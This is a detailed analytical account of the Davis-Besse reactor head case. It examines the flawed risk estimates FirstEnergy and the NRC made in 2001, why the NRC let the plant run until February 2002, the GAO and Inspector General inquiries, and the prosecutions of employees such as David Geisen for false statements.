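FirstEnergy then grouped the nozzles by when staff had last inspected them. It said staff had seen 45 nozzles in the 1996, 1998 and 2000 outages, 5 in only the first two, and 15 only in 1996. (The consultants described the 15 as missed in 1996 and 1998, which does not fit FirstEnergy's nozzle counts.) For each group, FirstEnergy estimated the chances that inspectors would miss a leak, that the nozzle would then fail, and that the accident would damage the fuel. It calculated a total of about 0.0026 nozzle failures a year and a core damage frequency of 7 in a million a year.

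FirstEnergy assumed that an inspection had a 5 percent chance of missing a leak. Framatome, whose analysis it cited, had estimated 6 to 11 percent, but the consultants found that using those figures hardly changed the result. The larger error was applying the 5 percent figure to nozzles the camera never reached, where the chance of missing a leak was 100 percent. FirstEnergy also left out the four central nozzles, in effect giving them no risk, and three of them turned out to be leaking.

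The assessment was hard to reconcile with FirstEnergy's letters, in which the company attributed the deposits to flanges. At 1.1 new leaks a year, Davis-Besse would probably have developed one or two leaks since the April 2000 outage, and the company gave the NRC's advisory committee an estimate of 8.8 leaking nozzles. Even one leaking nozzle would have violated the ban on leakage through the pressure boundary.

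### How the NRC reached its own figure

The NRC's staff multiplied two numbers. The first was the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident, which they put at 0.02, or 1 in 50. The second was the chance that such an accident would damage the core:

0.02 a year × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or 5.4 in 100,000.

They took the 0.0027 from FirstEnergy. It was close to the 0.0025 in a model of the plant that a national laboratory had built for the NRC. Nearly all of that risk came from the chance that the low-pressure pumps would fail to recirculate the spilled coolant after the accident, perhaps because an operator did not start them correctly.

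The source of the 0.02 is much less clear. Nobody on the NRC's staff could estimate the chance of a nozzle being ejected. William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory had produced estimates, but the NRC considered them preliminary and apparently did not use them. When the consultants and GAO interviewed about a dozen people closely involved in the analysis, some credited the number to Shack and others to FirstEnergy or its contractors.

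In February 2004 the NRC gave GAO's consultants its best reconstruction of the risk calculation. NRC staff had kept the rates of crack growth and failure in FirstEnergy's model but removed the credit for finding leaks in 1996. This raised the estimated frequency of nozzle failure about 13-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.034 a year. An NRC analyst then lowered it to 0.02, reasoning that 0.034 reflected a pessimistic view of how cracks grow rather than a best estimate.

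If this account is right, FirstEnergy's low estimate depended almost entirely on the 1996 inspection. But the NRC had earlier written, in a December 2002 assessment that GAO quotes, that its own estimate gave credit only to the 1996 inspection. If so, the NRC discounted the 1998 and 2000 inspections but still trusted the incomplete one from 1996, and its estimate of 0.02 was probably too low. The surviving documents do not show which account is correct.

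### Seven weeks of risk

The NRC then had to convert a yearly rate into the risk of running from 31 December 2001 to 16 February 2002. That is 47 days, or 0.13 of a year:

5.4 in 100,000 a year × 0.13 year = 7 in a million.

The NRC reported 5 in a million. According to GAO, staff treated the seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and the NRC said it then changed 5.4 to 5.0 to account for uncertainties. The first step fits the NRC's December 2002 assessment, which put the chance of a nozzle ejection during the period at about 0.002, a tenth of 0.02. The second step is odd because uncertainty is a reason to give a range rather than a lower number.

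The estimate exceeded the NRC's guidelines with or without the rounding. The agency had no guide for deciding when to shut a plant down, so its staff used one written for changes to a plant's licence. Under that guide, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added 1 in 100,000 a year or more to the core damage frequency. It would consider a change that added between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, but would want more analysis. FirstEnergy's estimate was in this middle range, and the NRC's was more than five times the upper limit. The increase the NRC estimated would have roughly doubled the plant's normal core damage frequency, which GAO gives as 4 to 6.6 in 100,000 a year.

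A separate guide covered temporary relaxations of a plant's operating rules, such as leaving equipment out of service for longer. Its suggested limit was 5 in 10 million for the whole period. The NRC's figure of 5 in a million was ten times that limit, and the unrounded figure was 14 times the limit.

The cut from 0.034 to 0.02 mattered more than the rounding. With the original number, the seven-week risk would have been

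0.034 × 0.0027 × 0.13 = 1.2 in 100,000.

An industry guideline, which the NRC's staff also cited, set a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on temporary risk. The adjusted figure was below that ceiling but high enough for the guideline to call for measures to manage the risk.

### What GAO's consultants found missing

The consultants mainly criticized the NRC for calculating only the risk of a crack severing a nozzle. The staff had left out lengthwise cracks and the corrosion they could cause, which might have continued until the cladding burst.

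The NRC staff thought that leaking coolant would leave only dry, harmless crystals. The consultants thought the NRC should have expected some of the boric acid to still be wet when it reached the steel. Tests had already shown rapid corrosion. After the cavity was found, an NRC official said the staff had not considered EPRI's data because EPRI had not "submitted" the report. EPRI answered that it had published the data in 1998 and had not formally submitted them because the NRC charged a fee to do so.

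GAO found an internal NRC memorandum from December 1994 in which the agency accepted that a leak through a nozzle could corrode the head. The NRC had set the problem aside because some analyses suggested that the head would stay strong enough for at least six to nine years.

The NRC did not analyse the uncertainty in its estimate either. It told the consultants that its results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3" but gave no basis for this. Even if the true figure were a third of the estimated 5.4 in 100,000, it would be 1.8 in 100,000, which is still above the limit for licence changes. The consultants thought the true uncertainty was probably large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. The NRC's advisory committee had made a similar complaint at its first full meeting after the discovery. The committee later received a report by Fleming, a consultant, that drew partly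 on Davis-Besse to examine whether such risk assessments were adequate for regulatory decisions.

The consultants went further and claimed that a proper risk analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown", which is harder to accept. To include corrosion, the staff would have needed to estimate when a leak began, how fast it grew, how much acid stayed wet and how long the cladding would hold. The consultants acknowledged that some of these quantities were very uncertain. FirstEnergy had also told the NRC that the deposits came from flanges. A calculation in November 2001 that reflected these uncertainties might have produced a range too wide to support any decision, although that would have been a poor basis for approving a delay.

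### The NRC's defence

NRC officials told GAO that the estimate was acceptable because the situation would last only seven weeks, and that the agency had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants. In 2004 they added that the limit for licence changes applied to a yearly average. If the extra risk was 5.4 in 100,000 a year for 13 percent of the year and zero for the rest, the average was about 5 in a million a year, below the limit.

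The consultants called this reading unusual and inconsistent with the guide. GAO found no evidence that the NRC had used a yearly figure of 5 in a million before February 2004. By then, GAO and its consultants had challenged the estimate. It is reasonable to consider the length of the delay, since seven weeks at a given level of risk is less dangerous than a year, but the NRC already had a guideline for temporary risks, and its estimate exceeded that guideline by a wider margin than it exceeded the yearly one.

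The Commission argued more strongly in a January 2003 letter (NRC, 2003) that the cracks found in 2002 were of the size and type its staff had predicted, that none posed an immediate hazard, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody knew about. The inspection results support the staff on nozzle cracking. The only crack running around a nozzle extended about halfway through the wall, and the NRC later halved its estimate of the ejection frequency to about 0.01 a year.

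The fact that no nozzle came off is much weaker evidence. By the NRC's figures, the chance of an ejection in those seven weeks was about 0.25 percent. Even if the real risk had been ten times as high, the plant would have had about a 97 percent chance of getting through the period without one.

### The estimate with the cavity included

The NRC eventually calculated the risk from the plant's actual damage. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews events at operating plants and estimates how close each came to damaging a core. The NRC (2004) published a preliminary result for Davis-Besse in September 2004 and confirmed it the following January in its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). It estimated that conditions at the plant had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the shutdown.

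The analysts wanted to know how the year before March 2002 might have gone, so modeling the cavity as it was that month was not enough. They asked experts to estimate how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how fast the cavity and the cracks were growing. They then simulated many possible histories, counted those in which the head failed, and sorted the failures by the size of the break.

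| Size of break | Estimated frequency with the damaged head, per year |
|---|---|
| Small | 0.17 |
| Medium | 0.015 |
| Large | 0.03 |

Together these come to about 0.2 a year, or a one-in-five chance of losing coolant through the head. Nozzle ejection, the only failure in the 2001 calculation, contributed 0.01. On these figures, the NRC's staff had analysed nozzle ejection fairly well, but it made up only about a twentieth of the risk.

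The figure of 6 in 1,000 is about 110 times the NRC's yearly estimate from 2001, but corrosion does not explain the whole difference. In the autumn of 2002 FirstEnergy found two more faults. Debris and unsuitable coatings in the containment building could have clogged the sump, the pit from which pumps recirculate spilled coolant, and the high-pressure pumps could have failed if the water contained debris. The analysis covered all three problems together. In its most important sequence, a large break occurs, the sump clogs, and the pumps cannot cope with the reduced flow:

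0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, or nearly 5 in 1,000.

This sequence accounts for most of the total. A clogged sump does little harm unless coolant is spilling from the reactor, so the faults were much more dangerous together than separately. The 0.0027 in the NRC's 2001 calculation was therefore too low, for reasons that were unrelated to the head and that neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC had yet identified.

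The fairer comparison is with the analysts' results for the head alone, assuming that the sump and pumps worked normally.

| Estimate | Added chance of core damage in a year, per million |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, November 2001 | 7 |
| NRC, November 2001 | 54 |
| NRC, 2005, damaged head only | more than 100 |
| NRC, 2005, head, sump and pumps together | 6,000 |

The later estimates are uncertain too. Depending on the assumptions about the head and the sump, the combined result in the 2004 version ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. The analysts did not estimate the chance of a radioactive release, which the containment building might have prevented. But even the lowest result was above 1 in 1,000, the level at which the NRC calls an event a "significant" precursor. By the NRC's count, 18 events since 1979 had reached that level, and only four had been riskier than this one. Three Mile Island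 was the worst, followed by a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985.

The NRC's ordinary threshold for a precursor is a risk of 1 in a million. Before anybody knew about the cavity, the agency calculated that the seven-week delay carried five times that risk.

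## Why the NRC let the plant run until February 2002

The risk estimate was one of five tests NRC staff applied to FirstEnergy's request for more time. The tests, which the agency called safety principles, came from the same guide to licence changes as the risk limits. A senior NRC official told GAO that staff had not really used this approach for an operational decision before, and that Davis-Besse was a "learning tool".

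### The five principles

Staff applied the principles first in mid-September 2001 and again at the end of November, when they explained to the commissioners' assistants why they had dropped a plan to order the plant to shut down. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002) reproduced the slide from the November briefing. Gunter and Lochbaum both worked for groups critical of the NRC and drew on emails and memoranda that the agency had released. The table compares the slide with GAO's account of the September judgement.

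| Principle | Mid-September 2001 | 30 November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets current regulations | Met | Probably not met |
| Several barriers hold back radioactive material | Not met | One of three barriers probably degraded |
| Safety margins are sufficient | Not met | Margins probably reduced |
| Any added risk of core damage is small | Not met | Between 1.1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 a year |
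| Someone monitors the effects | Not met | Not until an inspection |

In September the staff thought that Davis-Besse was following the inspection rules but that the rules were too weak, because they did not require anyone to remove the insulation above the head to see the nozzles. That weakness accounted for three of the four failures. The plant failed the risk test because its estimated risk was close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain. By late November the staff had concluded that the plant probably had a leak and was therefore probably breaking the regulations too.

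The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, later reported that the risk principle was the only one staff expected the plant to definitely meet. It is doubtful that the plant met even that one, because the top of the range on the slide was 13 times the guide's upper limit.

Gunter and Lochbaum concluded that the NRC had knowingly violated its own safety policy. The guide's wording supports them, since it called for an evaluation to ensure that a change met all the principles. GAO was more cautious, noting that the guide did not explain how to apply the principles, whether one took precedence, or what to do about a plant that failed some of them.

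### The draft order

From October the staff followed what they called a dual track. They kept talking to the operators that had not agreed to inspect by 31 December, and they prepared orders to shut those plants down. The threat led Dominion Energy to agree to shut down two reactors in Virginia before the deadline. The staff also dropped the order for D.C. Cook, partly because its operator had sent detailed data from past inspections, so Davis-Besse was the only plant still facing an order.

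On 31 October, NRC managers decided that the shutdown orders would take effect on 31 December rather than immediately. Brian Sheron wrote two weeks later that the agency could have argued for an immediate shutdown but was using its discretion. Another manager wrote that it would "clearly be punitive" to close a plant and leave it waiting a month for inspection equipment. One engineer believed there were only two suitable sets of equipment in the country.

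An index of records that the NRC later released lists a 19-page draft of the Davis-Besse order dated 6 November. On 16 November Samuel Collins, the head of the NRC's reactor office, sent a draft to William Travers, the agency's executive director for operations. Collins wrote that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond 31 December without the inspections. In a draft cover letter to FirstEnergy, NRC staff wrote that the company's letters of 4 September, 17 October, 30 October and 1 November gave no adequate basis for waiting, and concluded that "a potentially hazardous condition exists".

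On 19 November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told FirstEnergy that it had found nothing to distinguish Davis-Besse from the similar plants where cracks had been found. It considered an inspection the only way to get reasonable assurance that the nozzles were sound. Two days later Travers sent the draft order to the commissioners and told them that the staff intended to issue it after at least five business days. The agency's lawyers had raised no legal objection.

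### The problem of proof

Davis-Besse's licence required it to shut down completely within 30 hours if it found any leakage through the pressure boundary. The NRC's staff believed the plant probably had a leak, and FirstEnergy barely disputed this. In a risk evaluation presented on 28 November, the company estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. Gunter and Lochbaum wrote that Guy Campbell, the vice president in charge of the plant, had conceded to an NRC analyst on 8 November that at least one nozzle leaked. GAO reported that a manager had agreed leakage was likely, which is probably closer to what Campbell meant, since nobody had seen a leak.

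Many of the staff told Bell they were unwilling to act against an operator without absolute proof of a violation. They could get that proof only by inspecting the head, which required a shutdown. GAO called this a "Catch-22". The Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum's employer, argued that an agency with such a standard would probably never order a shutdown; the NRC had ordered only one in 28 years.

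The regulations did not require the NRC to prove there was a leak before ordering a shutdown. It could order one if it established that the operator had violated its licence, or if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The staff had drafted the Davis-Besse order on the second ground.

The Commission relied on this distinction when it later defended its staff. It accepted that they could not have based an order on a licence violation without a known leak, and said they had never planned to. This is a good answer to the claim that the law required absolute proof, but makes the staff's hesitation harder to understand. Collins told Bell there was a legal problem with writing an order without knowing for certain that the plant had cracks. Yet a senior NRC lawyer told Bell that the order was lawful, and that whether to issue it was a technical and policy judgement for Collins's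 office.

The NRC let the plant keep running partly because its staff expected a challenge in court. One senior official told Bell that litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to make sure it would win, and that Davis-Besse was a grey area. But FirstEnergy's president said he had told Collins, shortly before the draft went to the commissioners, that an order was unnecessary. He said that if the technical staff remained unconvinced, the NRC only had to telephone him and the plant would shut down before 31 December. Collins confirmed that the company had made this offer.

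The choice of date also weakened the staff's position. The staff had picked 31 December to give operators five months to arrange inspections, not for any technical reason. When the draft order reached the commissioners' assistants, they asked why the plant would be safe on that day but not a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. Gunter and Lochbaum called the decision not to demand an immediate shutdown "the fundamental mistake", since an agency that had accepted one arbitrary date could hardly object to another. Their criticism of the date is too harsh, because any deadline that allows for preparation is partly arbitrary. The case for the order was that nobody had properly inspected the nozzles, which would still be true in January.

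### What FirstEnergy offered

On about 27 November a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president. He told him that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list the same afternoon. Travers, in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, a draft memorandum of December 2001, set out the company's five commitments:

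- to shut down by 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than planned;
- to examine all the nozzles both visually and with methods that test the metal without damaging it;
- to lower the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F;
- to keep backup safety systems available by postponing maintenance and testing;
- to provide extra training and dedicated staff to reduce human error.

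The earlier date did most to limit the growth of cracks. Rich Barrett, an NRC manager, compared the options in an email of 27 November that Gunter and Lochbaum quoted. He counted one unit of growth for each month at the old temperature, and used FirstEnergy's claim that the lower temperature would slow cracks by 16 percent:

- shutdown on 31 December: 1 month × 1 = 1 unit;
- shutdown on 16 February at the lower temperature: 2.5 months × 0.84 = 2.1 units;
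- shutdown on 31 March: 4 months × 1 = 4 units.

Barrett thought this "a pretty good compromise". The offer removed 1.9 units of growth from FirstEnergy's original plan, 1.5 of them because of the earlier date. It still allowed about twice as much growth as the staff's deadline.

The lower temperature achieved very little. Allen Hiser, who was reviewing the responses for the NRC, wrote that on a pessimistic growth rate it would reduce a crack's growth by about 0.8 degrees of arc a month, or less than 2 degrees by the shutdown. The worst cracks at Oconee had run about 165 degrees around the nozzle. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". Gunter and Lochbaum accused FirstEnergy of making up the 16 percent, but Barrett's email suggests it was an estimate of how much crack growth would slow, which the company's table presented as a cut in the chance of core damage.

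Hiser's and FirstEnergy's figures together imply that a crack would have grown by about 5 degrees a month at the old temperature (0.8 ÷ 0.16), or less than 8 degrees in the seven weeks after 31 December. The danger from cracks around the nozzles therefore depended much more on how long the cracks already were than on the delay, which made the earlier inspections important.

NRC staff told GAO that the dedicated operator was the one measure with a significant effect on risk. This operator was to switch the emergency pumps to recirculating spilled coolant, the step that accounted for most of the estimated risk. The NRC understood that FirstEnergy would assign someone solely to this job. On 7 December, three days after the agency approved the delay, its inspectors reported that the plant would instead brief one of its unlicensed operators each day, who would also carry out normal duties and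 rounds.

Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, doubted that this would increase safety much. He wrote that the whole control room crew already concentrated on the switch, so the operator could add at most "another pair of eyes". A colleague argued in reply that the briefing and a checklist would still reduce errors and delay. Bell found no sign that the staff redid their risk analysis after learning what FirstEnergy meant.

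The Commission conceded the misunderstanding but said it had not affected the risk assessment. This may well be true, because the range on the 30 November slide excluded the compensating measures. But if so, the measures cannot have made the calculated risk acceptable. Bell found no written analysis from 2001 of how much the measures would reduce the risk. Some staff told him that the benefits of the earlier date and lower temperature were intuitive, while others, including senior managers, doubted that either had significant value.

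In hindsight, the commitment to test the nozzle metal was more useful than the lower temperature or the operator. It went beyond the visual examination the bulletin had recommended, and the ultrasonic tests in February led to the repair during which workers discovered the cavity.

### Two votes

After the public meeting on 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff members met privately for several hours. An associate director asked them to choose between FirstEnergy's offer and the order. Three voted for the order. He then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would fail, or another serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running until then.

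Collins had left before the votes. The next day he spoke to the three who had wanted the order, and they said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He decided to accept the offer, and the NRC confirmed this to FirstEnergy on 4 December. Nobody kept minutes or a list of those present, so the account of the votes comes from later interviews by Bell's investigators.

The unanimous answer is weaker support for the delay than it appears. The draft order stated that the NRC lacked assurance that the plant was safe, and someone could agree with that and still think an accident was unlikely in the next few weeks. The second vote required the staff to predict an accident, even though FirstEnergy was supposed to show why the plant could safely wait.

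The staff differed in how much they relied on the calculated risk. One official told GAO that he favoured the order because the data on cracking were too poor to show that a nozzle was unlikely to fail. Others accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate, and one recommended the delay without using it.

### The dispute over cost

Bell began his inquiry after a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists. His report of 30 December 2002, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, found that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Bell also criticised the standard of absolute proof and the NRC's failure to document the decision.

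Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners on 8 January 2003, and the NRC released his reply two days later. He accepted part of the finding on documentation and the misunderstood operator, but called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The Commission mainly argued that staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves about safety, citing the unanimous vote as evidence. It also pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later inspection, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify one. It dismissed criticism based on the corrosion as "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

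The staff considered cost. Reducing unnecessary burden on operators was one of the agency's performance goals, and Collins told Bell that staff should take the "business case" into account if they could still maintain safety. A senior official said they had thought about the large bill FirstEnergy would face, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. Cost also influenced the original deadline and the decision not to seek an immediate shutdown.

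None of this shows that the staff approved a delay they believed was unsafe. Bell's wording also overstates the finding, because he applied it to both FirstEnergy's request and the NRC's consent. The company plainly wanted to save money, but that is little evidence of why the NRC agreed. The Commission's defence is also incomplete, because Meserve did not mention the five principles and relied on the second vote without discussing the three people who had first voted for the order.

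The two sides agreed that the NRC had been prepared to issue the order, but Collins disputed this. He told Bell that he was not prepared to issue the draft order when he forwarded it, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis, and that he had only wanted to alert the commissioners. Bell found nobody else with that concern. Meserve wrote that no senior member of staff remembered Collins raising it, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. Collins's own memorandum of 16 November supports Bell and Meserve.

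GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to support or refute the Commission's position on cost. In its approval letter, the NRC had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment, but it did not send one until December 2002 and called the delay an "oversight". GAO found that even this document did not explain how the plant had satisfied the principles.

GAO concluded that the NRC's decision-making process lacked credibility because the agency had used an unsuitable guide without following it closely, set too high a standard of evidence, and relied on a flawed risk estimate. But GAO did "not necessarily question the decision", given how little the NRC knew at the time and that no accident followed. The lack of an accident is weak evidence that the decision was sound. GAO's stronger point is that without records, nobody outside the NRC could judge whether the decision was reasonable.

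### How much the false statements mattered

Neither inquiry answered this question. Bell and GAO both left FirstEnergy's conduct out of their reviews because other investigators were examining it. Meserve noted that Bell had not challenged the staff's assessment of the company's information, but Bell had excluded the adequacy of that information from his review from the start.

FirstEnergy's letters did not persuade the NRC staff that the nozzles were sound. The staff had read all four when they drafted the shutdown order. They thought the photographs were too poor to justify an exception, and according to GAO they gave the company no credit for the 1998 and 2000 inspections in their risk estimate. The main change between 21 and 29 November was that FirstEnergy offered an earlier shutdown date and other commitments.

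The letters had more influence on the staff's belief that no nozzle was close to failing. That belief depended on when any cracks had begun, and therefore on FirstEnergy's account of the 1996 inspection. Bell learned that in late November the staff were debating the starting date for cracking and how much credit to give past inspections. In its December 2002 assessment, the NRC gave four reasons for judging the risk acceptably small: FirstEnergy's information on those inspections, the staff's preliminary study of nozzle cracking, the cracks found at similar plants, and work by the agency's researchers.

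Two drafts of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff status report differ on how much the decision relied on the company. In one, the staff wrote that FirstEnergy "has provided sufficient information" to justify running the plant until 16 February, and named that information as a basis for their finding. In the other, they wrote only that sufficient information "is available", the wording that appeared in the report of 30 November. The change may have been only editorial, but it obscured the company's role in providing the evidence.

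FirstEnergy's omissions probably mattered more than its inflated counts. NRC staff were looking for direct evidence of a leak, but FirstEnergy blamed the flanges and did not describe the red, hardened boric acid of 2000. An accurate description would have given the NRC grounds under the bulletin to presume a leak while the reactor was still running. It might also have made someone think of corrosion, which one NRC engineer told Bell "was not on the radar screen".

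The staff share the blame for not learning more, because they had doubts and access to the tapes but did not watch them in full until 2002. Still, three of them wanted the order even though they did not know how bad the deposits were. If FirstEnergy had described the head accurately, the NRC would probably have insisted on a December shutdown. According to the company's president, a phone call would have been enough to get one.

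## The cases against individual employees

Prosecutors could show that FirstEnergy's letters were false much more easily than they could show that a particular person had known this at the time. In January 2006 a federal grand jury indicted David Geisen, Andrew Siemaszko and the contractor Rodney Cook. Prasoon Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements, in which they admitted facts and the government held back charges. Juries convicted Geisen and Siemaszko and acquitted Cook. But the NRC's own judges decided, in the agency's case against Geisen, that its staff had not proved he knew the letters were false.

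### Charges, verdicts and sentences

The first of the indictment's five counts accused the men of a scheme, carried out through all the letters and meetings, to conceal the condition of the reactor head and the results of past inspections. The other four counts each concerned a single letter, one dated 17 October, two dated 30 October and one dated 1 November. Cook faced every count except the one about the letter with the photographs.

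Geisen and Cook asked to be tried separately from Siemaszko, and their trial took place in Toledo in October 2007. After three days of deliberation, the jurors acquitted Cook but could agree on only some of the charges against Geisen. The judge urged them to keep deliberating, and they convicted Geisen on the concealment count and on both counts about the 30 October letters. They acquitted him on the other two, as his lawyers O'Toole, Hibey and colleagues noted in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, a 2011 Supreme Court filing.

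The split verdict is hard to explain. The letter of 17 October and the risk analysis of 30 October made the same claims about the 1996 inspection, and Geisen initialled the green sheets for both. The jurors may have thought he had learned more about the deposits in between, but that would not explain why they acquitted him over the letter of 1 November, which repeated the claims.

| Person | Position in 2001 | Outcome | Sentence |
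|---|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Manager of design basis engineering | Convicted on three counts, October 2007 | Four months' home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours' community service, $7,500 fine |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Reactor coolant system engineer | Convicted on three counts, August 2008 | Three years' probation, $4,500 fine |
| Rodney Cook | Contractor | Acquitted, October 2007 | None |
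| Prasoon Goyal | Engineer | Deferred prosecution agreement | None |

Official sources give different dates for the convictions of Geisen and Siemaszko. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) dates Geisen's conviction to 30 October 2007, but the department's notice about Siemaszko dates it to 31 October. The NRC digest of 2014 gives 30 October 2007 for both men, but a different jury convicted Siemaszko on 26 August 2008, the date of the Justice Department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008).

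### What the prosecutors had to prove

The charges came under section 1001, the federal law on false statements. The Sixth Circuit listed five elements that the government has to prove:

1. the defendant made a statement;
2. the statement was false or fraudulent;
3. it was material;
4. the defendant made it knowingly and willfully;
5. it concerned an activity within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

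Nobody disputed the fifth element, and Geisen admitted on the stand that statements in the letters were false. The NRC had named the letters as a basis for its decision of 4 December, so it was hard to argue that they were immaterial. Geisen had also written the photograph captions himself. The remaining issue was the fourth element, which required both that he knew a statement was false and that he intended to deceive.

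### The evidence that Geisen knew

Most of this evidence was circumstantial, and much of it concerned what Geisen had read. He had lifted Siemaszko's hold on the head in 2000. In June 2001 he approved the memorandum acknowledging that boric acid had prevented a detailed inspection. Goyal had emailed him that cleaning the head should be a top priority, and that the five nozzles at its centre were made the same way as the cracked ones at Oconee. On 11 August Goyal wrote that crews could not clean the head through the existing openings, and that Siemaszko wanted three large holes cut.

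Greg Gibbs, a consultant preparing for the next outage, had reported deep deposits on the head. Geisen told an NRC investigator that he read this report some time after 11 October, so possibly before the letters of 30 October. The NRC staff's 2006 order against Geisen described another warning he had received. A senior adviser at FirstEnergy had watched footage of the head, and when Geisen asked what he thought of it, he replied that the boric acid would rule out the kind of examination EPRI was then describing in a draft guide.

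All this is good evidence that Geisen knew about the deposits left in 2000. It is weaker evidence that he knew the 1996 figure was wrong, and FirstEnergy's safety case depended on that figure. To show that he knew it was wrong, the government tried to prove that he had watched the tapes.

Its main witness on this point was John Martin, who had interviewed Geisen in March 2002, apparently as a consultant to FirstEnergy. Reading from his handwritten notes, Martin testified that Geisen had mentioned viewing the tapes in August 2001, while preparing to deal with the NRC. Anyone who had watched the whole 1996 tape would have known that it was narrated and that the camera reached fewer than 65 nozzles, contrary to what FirstEnergy told the NRC.

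Geisen testified that he had not reviewed the tapes before he wrote the captions. But in 2002 he had told NRC investigators that he viewed portions of all three tapes in early October 2001. The earlier statement helped the prosecution, though the portions he viewed might not have included the parts that mattered.

Some of his later statements are poor evidence of what he believed in autumn 2001. In a company interview in June 2002, for example, he said that the inspection had clearly not followed the plant's procedure, but by then workers had found the cavity and investigators had spent three months studying its causes.

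Geisen maintained he had relied on his colleagues in good faith, but admitted he had done a poor job of confirming what he told the NRC. His lawyers argued that the government had shown no motive for him to lie about inspections he had not carried out, beyond a general wish to help his employer, which almost any employee could have.

### Deliberate ignorance

At the end of the trial, the government asked the judge to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance, and he agreed. Under this doctrine, a defendant cannot escape conviction by deliberately ignoring an obvious risk that he is breaking the law. The appeals court had earlier warned judges to use the instruction sparingly because it could lead jurors to convict someone who was merely negligent.

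The instruction required jurors to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt that Geisen was aware of a high probability that the submissions were false or concealed material facts. The judge also told them that "carelessness, or negligence, or foolishness" was not the same as knowledge and not enough to convict.

Carelessness and deliberate ignorance can look identical from the outside, but they differ in what the person suspects. A manager is careless if he fails to check a figure because it does not occur to him that it may be wrong, and deliberately ignorant if he thinks it is very probably wrong and avoids finding out.

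The government argued that Geisen had vouched for the 11 October slide, the 1996 figure and the photograph captions without checking them. Carelessness could also explain each of these lapses. They look worse because Geisen had already received warnings about thick deposits, which gave him reason to doubt a claim of complete inspection. The appeal court relied on the lapses and the warnings together when it held that a rational jury could find he had chosen not to inform himself.

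Geisen also objected that the deliberate ignorance theory contradicted the rest of the prosecution's case, because a person cannot both know a fact and be ignorant of it. The court replied that any mistake in giving the instruction was harmless as long as there was enough evidence of actual knowledge, because if nothing in the evidence supported deliberate ignorance, jurors who followed the instruction would not have convicted on that ground. This is a weak answer to his objection, because it assumes the jurors distinguished the two ideas he thought they had confused.

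The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information* states that prosecutors proved Geisen knew the information was false. The verdict does not show whether the jury found that, or found only that he strongly suspected it was false and did not check.

### The appeals

On 15 July 2010 the Sixth Circuit upheld all three of Geisen's convictions and, in a separate opinion, Siemaszko's. In Geisen's case the judges asked only whether any rational jury could have found that he knew the statements were false, resolving every conflict in the testimony in the government's favour. The three counts contained 21 allegations in total, and one false statement was enough to sustain a count.

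The court thought the count about the photographs was probably the strongest, because Geisen wrote the captions himself. The trial judge had refused to overturn the verdict but called the case a close one.

Judge Gilbert Merritt agreed that the evidence was sufficient but would have ordered a new trial. Four government witnesses, Goyal, Moffitt, Miller and Wuokko, had told the jury about their negotiations with prosecutors. Before the indictment, the government had offered Geisen a deferred prosecution agreement too. It would have required him to cooperate with the government and to admit that he had knowingly and deliberately caused false statements to the NRC. He refused, and the trial judge would not let the jury hear about it.

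Merritt thought the jury might have concluded from this evidence that an innocent man is more likely than a guilty one to refuse such a deal, and that the government's offer suggested it considered Geisen no more culpable than the witnesses it had spared. Without the evidence, jurors might have assumed he was on trial because he was more culpable than they were.

The other two judges answered the first point fairly well. Geisen could have refused the offer for other reasons, such as his career in the industry or a belief that the government's case was weak, and exploring them would have meant asking about his conversations with his lawyers. This does not answer Merritt's second point, because the offer was the government's act and the jury could have learned of it without examining Geisen's motives.

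Geisen then asked the Supreme Court to rule that deliberate ignorance applies only where a defendant avoided learning the facts in order to have a defence if prosecuted. He also challenged the rule that a mistaken jury instruction is automatically harmless when there is enough evidence of actual knowledge. The Court declined to hear the case.

### The NRC's own case against Geisen

On 4 January 2006, two weeks before the indictment became public, the NRC's staff banned Geisen from all NRC-licensed work for five years. They accused him of deliberate misconduct, which under the NRC's rules includes knowingly giving it incomplete or inaccurate information. One passage of the order against Geisen mistakenly contains Goyal's name, presumably because the staff were preparing a similar order against Goyal.

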